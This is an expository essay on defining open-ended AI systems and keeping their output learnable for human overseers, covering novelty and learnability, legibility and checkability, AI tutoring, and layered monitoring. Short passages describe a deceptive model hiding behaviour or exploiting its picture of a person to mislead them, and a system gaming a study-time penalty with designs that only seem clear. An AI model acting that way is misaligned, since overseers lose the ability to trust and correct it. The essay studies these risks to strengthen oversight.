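# Keeping the Output of Open-Ended AI Systems Learnable and Understandable to People

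## What open-endedness means and why it depends on the observer

An open-ended system indefinitely produces new things that somebody can still learn from. Biological evolution is the standard example. It began with something like a single cell, has since produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence, and shows no sign of finishing after several billion years. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compare it to a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature. Most computer programs stop when they solve their problem or get stuck. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds simulated worlds full of evolving creatures, spent decades trying to write a program that keeps producing new things as evolution does, and Stanley and colleagues judged in 2017 that nobody had come close.

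Some AI systems come closer, at least within narrow domains. One is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, traces how the program learned joseki, the standard corner openings that human players study. Within hours it found a beginner's opening and then harder ones, with the stones in looser formations. Later in training it dropped one favoured corner sequence for a better one, and then found further variations. The progression reminds human players of discovering the same openings themselves.

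Another example is POET, a program that trains a population of agents, each in its own simulated terrain, and mutates the terrains as training goes on. POET occasionally moves an agent into a different terrain, and the population eventually solves courses that no agent could master by training on them directly. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) treats both POET and self-play in Go as archetypes of open-endedness.

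Even a random-number generator can produce endless new output, so a useful definition has to distinguish invention from mere change, which seems to require a point of view. Stanley and colleagues give the example of bicycle gears, which are an innovation only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this dependence on an observer central to their definition. They also use it to argue, on safety grounds, that the systems worth building are those people can keep learning from.

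### The definition

A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, and so on. An artifact is anything the system makes that somebody can examine, such as a game strategy, a program, a proof or a design. An observer, which may be a person, a group or a machine, watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses the model to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, so a surprising artifact gives a high loss. Because the system may behave randomly, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], which is the average over that randomness.

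The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

No matter when the observer stops learning, every artifact produced after that point is eventually followed by one that the observer would find harder to predict.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

For any artifact, an observer who has seen more of what came before it predicts it better than one who has seen less.

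A system is open-ended for a given observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to that observer. They are novel if, with the observer's knowledge held fixed, artifacts further in the future are harder to predict. They are learnable if a given artifact becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more history. These conditions are compatible because the first varies the artifact and the second varies the observer's knowledge. An open-ended system therefore surprises the observer in a way that, in a phrase Hughes and colleagues borrow from Soros, "makes sense in retrospect".

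Unpredictability is therefore part of the definition, so better engineering can't remove it from an open-ended system. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition to study risks, and explain in *Position* that with common choices of loss, a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. At every moment, then, there are future artifacts that the observer considers less likely than any chosen so far.

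The observer decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting by choosing the loss, so the loss captures what is interesting even though the conditions never use that word. Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student following another laboratory's papers, who ignores the choice of font and attends closely to a method that beats earlier results. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise anybody could declare any system open-ended by discarding its output and scoring artifacts they had invented.

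### A table of losses

Some invented numbers illustrate the conditions. Suppose the artifacts are eight successive versions of a Go program, and the loss measures how badly an observer predicts each version's moves. The rows show how much history the observer has seen, and the columns show which version the observer is predicting.

| History seen | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
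| Version 1 only | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Versions 1–2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Versions 1–3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Versions 1–4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Each row of the table shows novelty. An observer who stopped after two versions has losses of 4.1, 5.2, 5.0 and 6.0 on versions 5 to 8. Version 7 is slightly easier than version 6, but the novelty condition still allows this because version 8 is harder than both. Version 8 would also need a harder successor, and so on, so a finite table can only illustrate the condition. Learnability appears in the columns, where the loss on version 8 falls from 6.6 to 6.0, 5.4 and 4.8 as the observer studies more of the earlier versions.

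Now let those figures belong to a strong observer, perhaps another machine, and give a human these instead:

| History seen | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 only | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Versions 1–2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Versions 1–3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Versions 1–4 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

Novelty still holds, because in every row some later version is harder to predict. The human also still improves on version 5. But the column for version 6 stalls at 5.0, and for version 8 more study makes the predictions slightly worse, as can happen when a person forgets early material while learning later material. Learnability fails if even one column fails. The system is therefore no longer open-ended for the human, although it hasn't changed and is still open-ended for the strong observer.

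The human might not notice the difference, because surprising artifacts keep arriving in both tables. To detect it, someone would have to test whether further study still helps.

### Noise

The learnability condition is meant to exclude noise, which had already caused problems in research on curious machines. A common way to make an agent explore is to reward it for encountering things it fails to predict. A television showing random images never becomes predictable, so such an agent might watch it forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The experiment confirmed that such randomness can be a real problem for curiosity. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the agent fails to distinguish noise from ignorance that more data would reduce.

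Hughes and colleagues use the example of two televisions. The first shows uniform random noise forever. Once the observer has learned what the noise is like on average, there is nothing left to discover. Every row of the table is flat because no later frame is expected to be harder to predict than any other, so novelty fails. (Strictly, learnability also fails once the observer's model has settled, because the loss can't fall any further.) On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a new and arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels carry no information about the next one, so the columns do not generally fall and learnability fails.

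Novelty that is mostly noise also turns up in experiments. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world of language-model agents whose written artifacts can persist and shape later ones. It compares several versions of that world using a complexity score that combines vocabulary, compressibility, sentence structure and how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Two versions had high rates of novelty but scored only 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, against 0.68 in the core version and 0.73 in one with creative agents. Little in those two versions built on what came before. The study concludes that novelty has to be accompanied by lineage and rising complexity, which addresses much the same problem as requiring learnability but in a different way.

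What counts as noise depends in turn on the observer, and classical information theory is of limited help here. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) points out that pure noise scores highest on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no observer with realistic computing power can tell from true randomness without the secret seed. An observer who has the seed can predict every digit. The output is open-ended to neither observer, because it is noise to the first and fully predictable to the second.

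Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing can extract from data, excluding randomness. A rough estimate is the area between a learner's loss curve and its final loss. Epiplexity is similar to learnability. It also explains why self-play in Go is puzzling under classical measures of information. The rules are short, and an observer with unlimited computing could work out everything that follows from them, so by those measures the trained program contains almost no new information. Only an observer who cannot do the whole calculation has something to learn.

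### Observers with different limits

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which may find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. Nor is it open-ended for a superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, which can analyse every design but finds none of them new.

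AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, allows a finer version of the same comparison in Go. An oracle that already knows perfect play, and scores each version of the program by how often it would win against the oracle's own strategy, never finds any version novel. An average player finds the program novel early in training, but at some point can no longer learn from it, because its style is too unusual for the player to work out how to improve. An expert reaches that point later. (What players have actually learned from these programs is a separate question.) Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only while its observers can learn from it.

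Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. Every real observer stops at some time horizon, τ, and a system may be open-ended up to τ without being so forever. For about a month of training, people kept seeing new abilities in AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its progress then began to plateau, so Hughes and colleagues put its horizon at about a month. Their novelty formula cannot literally hold over a bounded period, because some artifact in that period must be the hardest to predict, with none harder after it. The finite version is therefore best read as a claim about the trend.

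Memory sets a different kind of limit. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order, from simple articles to difficult ones, will find for a long time that earlier articles help with later ones. Eventually they start to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, even though they once read all they needed. More history no longer helps, so the sequence stops being learnable for that reader, as the lower rows of the human's table show. A machine with a larger memory could keep learning well past that point and judge the sequence open-ended when people no longer do. According to Hughes and colleagues, human technology has escaped this limit so far because people compress what they know into a form that collective memory can hold.

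Although open-endedness depends on the observer, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended once the observer and the loss are fixed. For human observers, the experiment would measure how well people predict what the system does next. Running it at every step is slow, so a developer may instead build in a proxy observer, a model that stands in for the person when the system selects or rewards artifacts. A proxy can keep learning after the person's predictions have stopped improving, in which case the system may continue to score well.

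### Variants and rivals

The conditions are strict. Learnability requires the expected loss to fall with every single addition to the history, and few human learners are that steady. Hughes and colleagues offer a relaxed version, in which it need only be unlikely that more history fails to help:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ,

where δ is some small probability. Under this version the slight rise in the human's last row could be forgivable if it were a rare accident. As a steady pattern it would still fail.

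They also restate the definition in terms of compression, replacing the loss with the number of bits an observer needs to describe an artifact, given the history so far. Novelty then means that later artifacts take more bits, and learnability means that more history reduces the number. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a forerunner of this idea in 2010, that a stimulus interests an observer when it improves the observer's predictive model.

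Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) brought in an observer before Hughes and colleagues did. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, they call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something that the observer considers new. This definition requires an infinite horizon and implies that the process must produce infinitely many distinct things. They let the observer decide what "new" means, and they admit that trivial cases qualify as open-ended. For example, a machine that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on is open-ended for a naive observer. To exclude such cases, they suggest either requiring substantial newness or looking for processes that invent new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

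Hughes and colleagues make the same idea more precise by defining "new" as hard to predict under the observer's current model, and they also require the output to be learnable. This definition excludes counting once the observer has learned the rule, because every later number is equally easy to predict. It also excludes white noise.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could meet both conditions, producing novel and learnable strategies indefinitely, without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They propose an alternative definition for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. For each level of reward, they calculate the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to reach it. The environment is open-ended if some agent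 can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A row of finitely many slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best of n machines takes at most log n units of information, however long the agent plays.

The objection is valid but limited. Hughes and colleagues grant that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. Other researchers found simple strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that amateurs can learn. But Zhu and Van Roy's measure involves no observer. It tracks whether an agent is still gaining useful information and does not measure whether anybody else can follow, so the observer-relative definition remains more useful for studying what people can go on learning.

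### Learnable, legible, checkable, interpretable

Researchers often use these four words interchangeably. In the sense above, a sequence of artifacts is learnable for an observer if seeing more of it helps that observer predict the rest.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a single output and spot any errors in it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, compare legibility to the written opinions in which courts explain their decisions. They measured it by giving people limited time to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct.

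Checkability involves a verifier that is weaker than the system it checks. It combines two requirements. Completeness means that the verifier accepts the system's correct outputs. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect outputs, including those an adversary has designed to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues also wrote into completeness that the system always answers correctly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, take that out, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for those it gets right. If v = 1 stands for acceptance and v = 0 for rejection, their conditions for every problem x are:

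- Completeness: if the system's own solution π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for any solution z′ whatever, if z′ is incorrect, then v(x, z′) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against adversaries from the same model class as the system itself. They also call a system "legible to the verifier" when it approximately meets their conditions, which is one source of the confusion between checkability and legibility. They concede, however, that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

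Internal interpretability concerns the computation that produced the output. Kirchner and colleagues call it explainability and treat it as a complement to legibility. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, rightly or wrongly, and may be arbitrarily complex. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer without considering how the model arrived at it.

In practice, an output can have one of these properties and lack another. A proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, may accept a million-line proof that nobody can read, which makes the proof checkable but not legible. A series of clear solutions to unrelated problems is legible, but it is not learnable if no solution helps people guess the next. Someone who follows a series of machine-designed circuits may get steadily better at predicting the next layout and still be unable to spot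 faults in them. Engineers might trace exactly which parts of a neural network led to a medical diagnosis and still not know whether the diagnosis is right.

### Predicting a sequence and understanding it

As the circuit example suggests, an observer can meet the formal condition for learnability without understanding why an artifact works. The observer only has to get better at predicting the sequence. A Go player, for example, might learn that the program's next version will probably invade a certain corner early without knowing why the invasion succeeds.

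*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of planetary observations into three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both compress the data, but only Kepler improves anyone's understanding of planetary motion. The example matters for the compression version of the definition because a shorthand built from past records would also shorten later ones, and so would count as learning, at least for a time. Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes prediction and compression possible but is not the same as either. They also describe "opaque understanding", which combines great predictive power with a complexity that nobody can read.

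Even Kepler could not explain why the planets moved as they did until Isaac Newton's theory of forces, which came after his death, supplied the reason. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns the forces behind them. They trained one on simulated orbits until it could predict planetary paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force acting on a planet. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on the slice of data used. Judged by ℓ(t, T) on orbits, this network would be an excellent observer, even though it had not found the principle that generates them.

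*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains why prediction is necessary for deep scientific understanding but not sufficient. Successful prediction alone does not show whether a model has found a real causal structure, relies on a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or predicts well because of an accident in its training data.

Hughes and colleagues do not always distinguish prediction from understanding. They argue that AlphaGo is learnable for humans because people who study it improve their win rate against it, but this is a gain in skill and does not obviously show a lower prediction loss. They also write that a system would stop being learnable if people no longer understood its artifacts. The formal condition does not imply this, since people might still predict artifacts they do not understand.

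The choice of loss can narrow the gap. In forward simulation, a test in which a person predicts what a system will output on new cases, it is harder to succeed by habit if the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. A loss could likewise score a Go player's predictions on positions where one stone has moved and the program's usual reply would now fail. To predict well there, the player needs some grasp of why that reply worked before. The definition permits a loss of this kind but does not require one, so a finding that people can still learn from a system is hard to interpret without knowing what they had to predict.

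## The view that systems should keep people able to learn from what they make

Hughes and colleagues argue from their definition that an open-ended system worth building should be able to help its human observers keep learning from its artifacts as those artifacts grow more complex.

People who hold this view want to avoid cases like the following. Suppose a system rewrites the control rules of a city's power grid every week. In the first months, the engineers can see why each change helps, and they notice when one would leave a hospital without backup supply. A year later, the changes still cut costs, but the engineers no longer know why. They can accept or refuse a change, but they can't make an informed request for a different one.

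The best reason to keep people able to learn from open-ended systems is that these systems are unpredictable by design. Developers can't list every dangerous output in advance and write a rule against each, so somebody has to recognise new dangers as they appear. Hughes and colleagues compare this to how societies have changed their norms and institutions over generations to govern increasingly capable people. They think some failures of open-ended systems may be unavoidable but solvable once they arise. Solving them will require somebody who still understands enough to do so.

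Sheth and colleagues express a related worry in symbols. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and let Mₜ be the observer's model after seeing the first t artifacts. The observer's estimate of the risk from a future artifact is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold chosen beforehand. One artifact may fall under the threshold while a later one exceeds it, so a single safety check can't certify the whole sequence. The estimate also depends on Mₜ. An observer who has stopped learning will judge next year's artifacts with this year's model.

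Hughes and colleagues also want people to keep understanding what a system produces so that its output stays useful. In a domain as broad as all of mathematics, a system might end up proving obscure theorems, and people couldn't steer it back if they couldn't tell which theorems matter.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as follows, with one premise (number 4) that Hughes and colleagues leave mostly implicit:

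1. To oversee and direct an open-ended system in an informed way, people must at least partly understand the significance of its artifacts.
2. The artifacts grow more complex, which makes them harder to understand.
3. So unless something helps people keep up, they will lose the ability to give informed oversight.
4. A system that people can't oversee in an informed way is not worth building, because it may be unsafe.
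5. A system whose artifacts people can't learn from is no longer open-ended for them.
6. So an open-ended system worth building must bring its human observers along.

The safety case depends only on the first four steps. Step 5 follows from the definition of open-endedness, and no longer meeting that definition does no harm in itself. If the grid system stops being open-ended for its engineers, it may be more dangerous than before or it may be safe, and we can't tell which from the definition. Step 5 does show that a developer who promises a system that is open-ended for people has already promised one that people can learn from.

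The claim that artifacts grow more complex is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition either. Novelty is defined only for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. Someone who keeps studying might find a later artifact easier than an earlier one, as when a short general proof replaces a dozen long special cases. Whether complexity grows faster than people learn is an empirical question for each system.

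The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, that oversight requires understanding. This premise is easier to defend when people must choose a direction than when they only have to accept or reject a finished product that they can test. A grid engineer who wants a safer design, for example, has to know what makes the present one unsafe.

### A sequence of ever better scams

Suppose a system produces scams. The first are crude requests for bank details. Later ones imitate a colleague's writing style, and later still the system runs several false identities over many months. A fraud investigator who has studied a thousand of them predicts the next one better than one who has studied a hundred. An investigator who stopped studying them a year ago will always find some later scam harder to predict than those before it. The sequence is both learnable and novel, so the system is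 open-ended for these investigators, even though it does great harm.

The example shows that learnability alone doesn't make a system safe. It might even make this one less safe, because a criminal can learn from the scams as readily as an investigator can. Sheth and colleagues also conclude formally that alignment, meaning agreement with human values, cannot be derived from novelty and learnability, and they introduce a separate loss to represent it.

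Hughes and colleagues have a good reply, because they claim only that learnability is necessary for oversight, not that it is sufficient. They describe solutions to the safety problems they list as "minimum specifications" for a system anyone would want to build. They also treat guidance as a further problem that remains even if people understand the system well enough to give informed feedback. Open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could modify, and a full solution would also have to bring unexpected and important artifacts to people's attention. In the scam case, learnability lets the investigators see what the system is getting better at, but someone must still have the authority and the means to shut it down.

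The reply answers the objection about scams, but calling learnability necessary is still a strong claim. Formal learnability covers every artifact, and an overseer needs less than that. The grid engineers might know which kinds of rule cause blackouts even if they can't predict the details of next week's rules.

The requirement looks more reasonable if the loss measures how badly people predict harm. Learnability would then mean that experience with the system makes people better at anticipating the damage it could do. Novelty would be unwelcome under this loss, because new kinds of harm would keep appearing that earlier experience had not prepared people for. A safety-minded developer would therefore want the system's designs to be both novel and learnable, and its dangers to be as familiar as possible. The definition allows an observer to apply one loss to the designs and another to the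 harm, although Hughes and colleagues don't propose this.

Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways a developer could meet the weaker requirement. Researchers could build interpretability tools that explain the system's behaviour from outside, but the tools would have to explain anything an open-ended system might invent. Developers could instead build systems that are easier to explain, or systems whose goal is to teach the people observing them.

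### Michie's ultra-strong machine learning

The idea of requiring a machine to teach is much older. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also write out what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a set of rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the program to teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data.

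Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give the criterion a modern form. They compare two similar groups of people. One group briefly studies examples of a task, and the other briefly studies a machine's explanation of what it learned from those examples. Both groups then put the material away and work on new cases. If τₕ is the average score of the self-taught group and τₑₓ is the average score of the group with explanations, the effect of the explanation is

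Eₑₓ = τₑₓ − τₕ.

The machine can count as ultra-strong only if Eₑₓ is above zero and a statistical test supports the difference. If the self-taught group scored 60% and the other group 75%, for example, the explanation would be worth 15 percentage points. (In a trial by Ai and colleagues, explanations written by language models gave no advantage over self-study.)

Michie's criterion uses a control group of people who study the problem alone, and it counts only improvement beyond theirs. The definition of learnability requires no such comparison, so an observer can satisfy it without anyone checking how well they would have done on their own. However, a program can meet Michie's criterion by teaching a single concept once, whereas Hughes and colleagues want people to keep learning for as long as the system runs.

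Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) already connected teaching with safety in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army. They aimed to build software that could tutor experts in domains too complex for people to master unaided, and they wanted machines to store knowledge in a form that both computers and people could interpret. They considered it dangerous to automate functions society depends on, such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning, without knowledge in such a form.

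They worked on chess endgames, partly because a computer could calculate perfect play. For the ending of king and queen against king and two bishops, a database held the result of perfect play from each of roughly a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen chess masters a single winning line of 71 moves from the database and invited them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One recognised many familiar manoeuvres but could find no pattern in when to use each one, and suspected that none existed.

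Three replies about one line of play are weak evidence, and the same master thought that more examples would help. Still, the case shows that a player could consult a database that is never wrong at every move without learning a method. The master also foresaw a difficulty in teaching one: "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary". A pupil might play better by following an imaginary pattern. Under Michie's criterion, which measures performance, that would be a success, even though the pupil would misunderstand why the moves work.

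### A model that forms a picture of its student

Unlike the programs of 1988, language models can hold a conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using that ability to help people keep up. They call most interpretability research inspective, meaning that researchers examine the model's internal parts. In agentic interpretability, the model takes an active part in explaining itself.

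The definition has three components. The language model is proactive, so it may offer unrequested clarifications. The exchange runs over many turns, so the person can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. Each side also forms a mental model of the other. The language model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to choose its next explanation. The person gradually forms a more accurate picture of the language model.

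Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero that can talk. Through conversation, it learns that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a superhuman concept, labeled "super_chess_37", through puzzles designed for that player. The tutor aims for what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance.

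If such tutoring worked, it would weaken the argument that growing complexity leads to lost oversight, because people's knowledge could grow along with the complexity of the artifacts. Kim and colleagues count improved human understanding as a goal in itself, whereas other interpretability research usually treats explanations as a means to ends such as debugging.

The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model might hide important behaviour, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals. This is a problem for any safety argument built on agentic interpretability, because oversight matters most in those cases. A deceptive model could also use a detailed picture of what a person does and doesn't know to mislead them.

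As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internal workings, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. That may expose some lies, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying it.

Even an honest model may explain its own behavior poorly. Native speakers can speak fluently without being able to state the grammar they follow, and Kim and colleagues note that models likewise have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly. They hope the person and the model can work out the reasons together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model answering them.

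Testing whether the tutoring worked would also be hard. The student's replies shape the lesson, so no two students receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what made the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest forward simulation as one measure. After lessons on a chess concept, the player would predict whether the concept applies in new positions. Where researchers can't query the concept directly, they could check whether the player's rating rises. Language models could play the student during development, though the final test would still need people.

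### Four ways to build the requirement in

So far the requirement is only an aspiration. To make a system meet it, a developer has to turn it into a rule that affects which artifacts the system makes or keeps.

The simplest rule is a filter, in which people examine each artifact and decide whether the system may build on it. Because a rejected artifact leaves no descendants, the filter also influences all later artifacts. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe an early example in CIGOL, a program that learned rules from examples and invented new concepts. The user showed it two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood on neighbouring squares. CIGOL first suggested a rule that was far too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, "p39", that linked rank 4 with rank 5 and rank 5 with rank 6, and asked the user to name the relation or reject it. The user typed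 "adjacent", and CIGOL added the concept to its program.

Michie and Hayes-Michie also tried a version that accepted every suggestion automatically, and incorrect generalisations usually ended up in the finished program. People had been catching real errors, at least in this small domain. But people can't examine thousands of artifacts a day, so Sheth and colleagues suggest adding layers, in which lightweight automatic monitors screen everything and pass the worrying cases to more capable supervisors.

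Another option, which Sheth and colleagues call a complexity budget, is to limit how quickly or how far successive artifacts may change. They offer it as a direction for research and give no formula. One way to make it precise would be to require that E[ℓ(t, t+1)] ≤ b for every t, where b is the budget and ℓ(t, t+1) is the loss on the next artifact for an observer who is up to date. The system can still be open-ended under this limit, because small changes can add up until the later artifacts are increasingly strange to somebody who stopped following long ago. The weakness of a hard cap is that it would exclude even an artifact as valuable as a cure for a disease if it were slightly too surprising.

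A developer could instead reward the system for teaching, perhaps by using Eₑₓ as part of its score. This targets the result Michie wanted, but it may lead the system to choose whatever is easiest to teach, since a large gain on a trivial topic would score higher than a small gain on an important one. Measuring the gain also requires a group of human learners each time.

The last option is to charge the system for the time that people need to understand each artifact. It would then choose the artifact with the highest value of

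score = value − λ × study hours,

where λ (lambda) is the price of an hour of study, in units of value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design A is worth 10 and takes 40 hours to understand, while design B is worth 8 and takes 5 hours.

| Design | Value | Study hours | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.75 |

At λ = 0.1 the system picks B, and at λ = 0.05 it picks A. The two designs tie when 10 − 40λ = 8 − 5λ, which gives λ = 2/35, or about 0.057. Unlike a fixed budget, the penalty lets the system pick a hard artifact if it is valuable enough. But the choice between A and B depends on a number that somebody has to set, and a fairly small change in that number reverses the result.

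The rule can also ignore the time that studying one artifact saves later. Suppose that understanding A teaches the engineers a principle, so that another design of the same kind, also worth 10, takes them only 4 hours. At λ = 0.1 this second design scores 9.6, and the pair scores 15.6, while two designs like B score 15. A system that compares artifacts one at a time would choose B and never reach the better pair. A penalty meant to keep people learning could therefore steer the system away from the artifacts that teach them most, unless it counts the hours saved later.

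Study hours also have to be counted until a test shows that the person understands. If counting stops when people say they understand, the system can improve its score by making designs that only seem clear.

### Speed, novelty and safety

All four rules make the system slower or less exploratory to keep its output understandable to people. Sheth and colleagues believe some such trade-off is unavoidable. They describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm. The researchers think art and games can tolerate more exploration with weaker guarantees, whereas drug discovery may need to go more slowly.

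Their main evidence is OpenClaw, a system of autonomous AI agents that users can extend with add-on "skills". It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, and its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

These figures show that one fast-growing project had many security flaws, but not that speed and novelty made those flaws unavoidable. Sheth and colleagues don't measure how novel the skills were or compare the project with a slower one, and they don't prove that the trade-off must exist. Vulnerable software registries are also not unique to open-ended systems.

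The claim also has a weaker and a much stronger version. The weaker one is that no system can maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once, which is believable, as it is for most sets of competing goals. The stronger one is that improving two must always worsen the third, which is probably false. For example, a better teaching method could cut the time needed to study each artifact, which would let a team examine more designs, or stranger ones, with the same care.

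A narrower version of the trade-off follows from arithmetic. Suppose a team has 200 hours a week for study. It can understand 40 designs that take 5 hours each, or 5 that take 40 hours each. If the system produces 40 of the harder designs every week, 35 go unstudied. Unless the team finds more hours or a faster way to study, it must accept slower output, easier designs or a growing backlog of designs that nobody understands. That backlog makes the system less safe only if safety depends on people understanding each design. A reliable way to check designs without understanding them would remove the trade-off.

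## The view that checking results can replace understanding them

People who hold this view would have a checker test everything an open-ended system produces and release only the artifacts that pass. Instead of studying each week's control rules, the grid engineers would write down once what any acceptable rules must achieve, for instance that no hospital ever loses its backup supply, and a program would test every new set against that requirement. The rules could then become very complicated without anyone having to spend time studying them.

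### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633. The simplest method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all fail. The 24th, 89, works because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, and the person who checks it doesn't need to know where it came from or trust whoever supplied it.

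The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. If the two factors are ten-digit primes, the same search takes up to about 455 million divisions, while multiplying the factors by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Better search methods narrow the gap but don't close it.

Not every answer is this easy to check. Somebody who wants to confirm that a chess move is the best available may have to search almost as much as the player who found it. The case for checking is therefore strongest when a system supplies a certificate, some extra object that makes its answer easy to verify. (Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker model can check, at some cost in capability.)

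Engineers already use certificates to show that a machine will settle down. Suppose a controller halves its error x every second, and let V(x) = x². After one second, V has fallen to (x/2)² = x²/4, a quarter of its previous value. This holds for every starting error and every later second, so nobody has to simulate the controller. V is a simple Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Writing such a function by hand may be hopeless for a neural network that runs a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes having AI search for the function and keeping the checker small.

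### A small checker for a very large proof

Formal proofs are the most extreme example of results that can be checked without being understood. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls the mathematician David Hilbert's definition, from about a century ago, of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines of the form "A" and "A implies B". A program that checks such a list does the same simple job at every line, so the millionth line is no harder to check than the tenth. Proof assistants use richer rules but work in a similar way.

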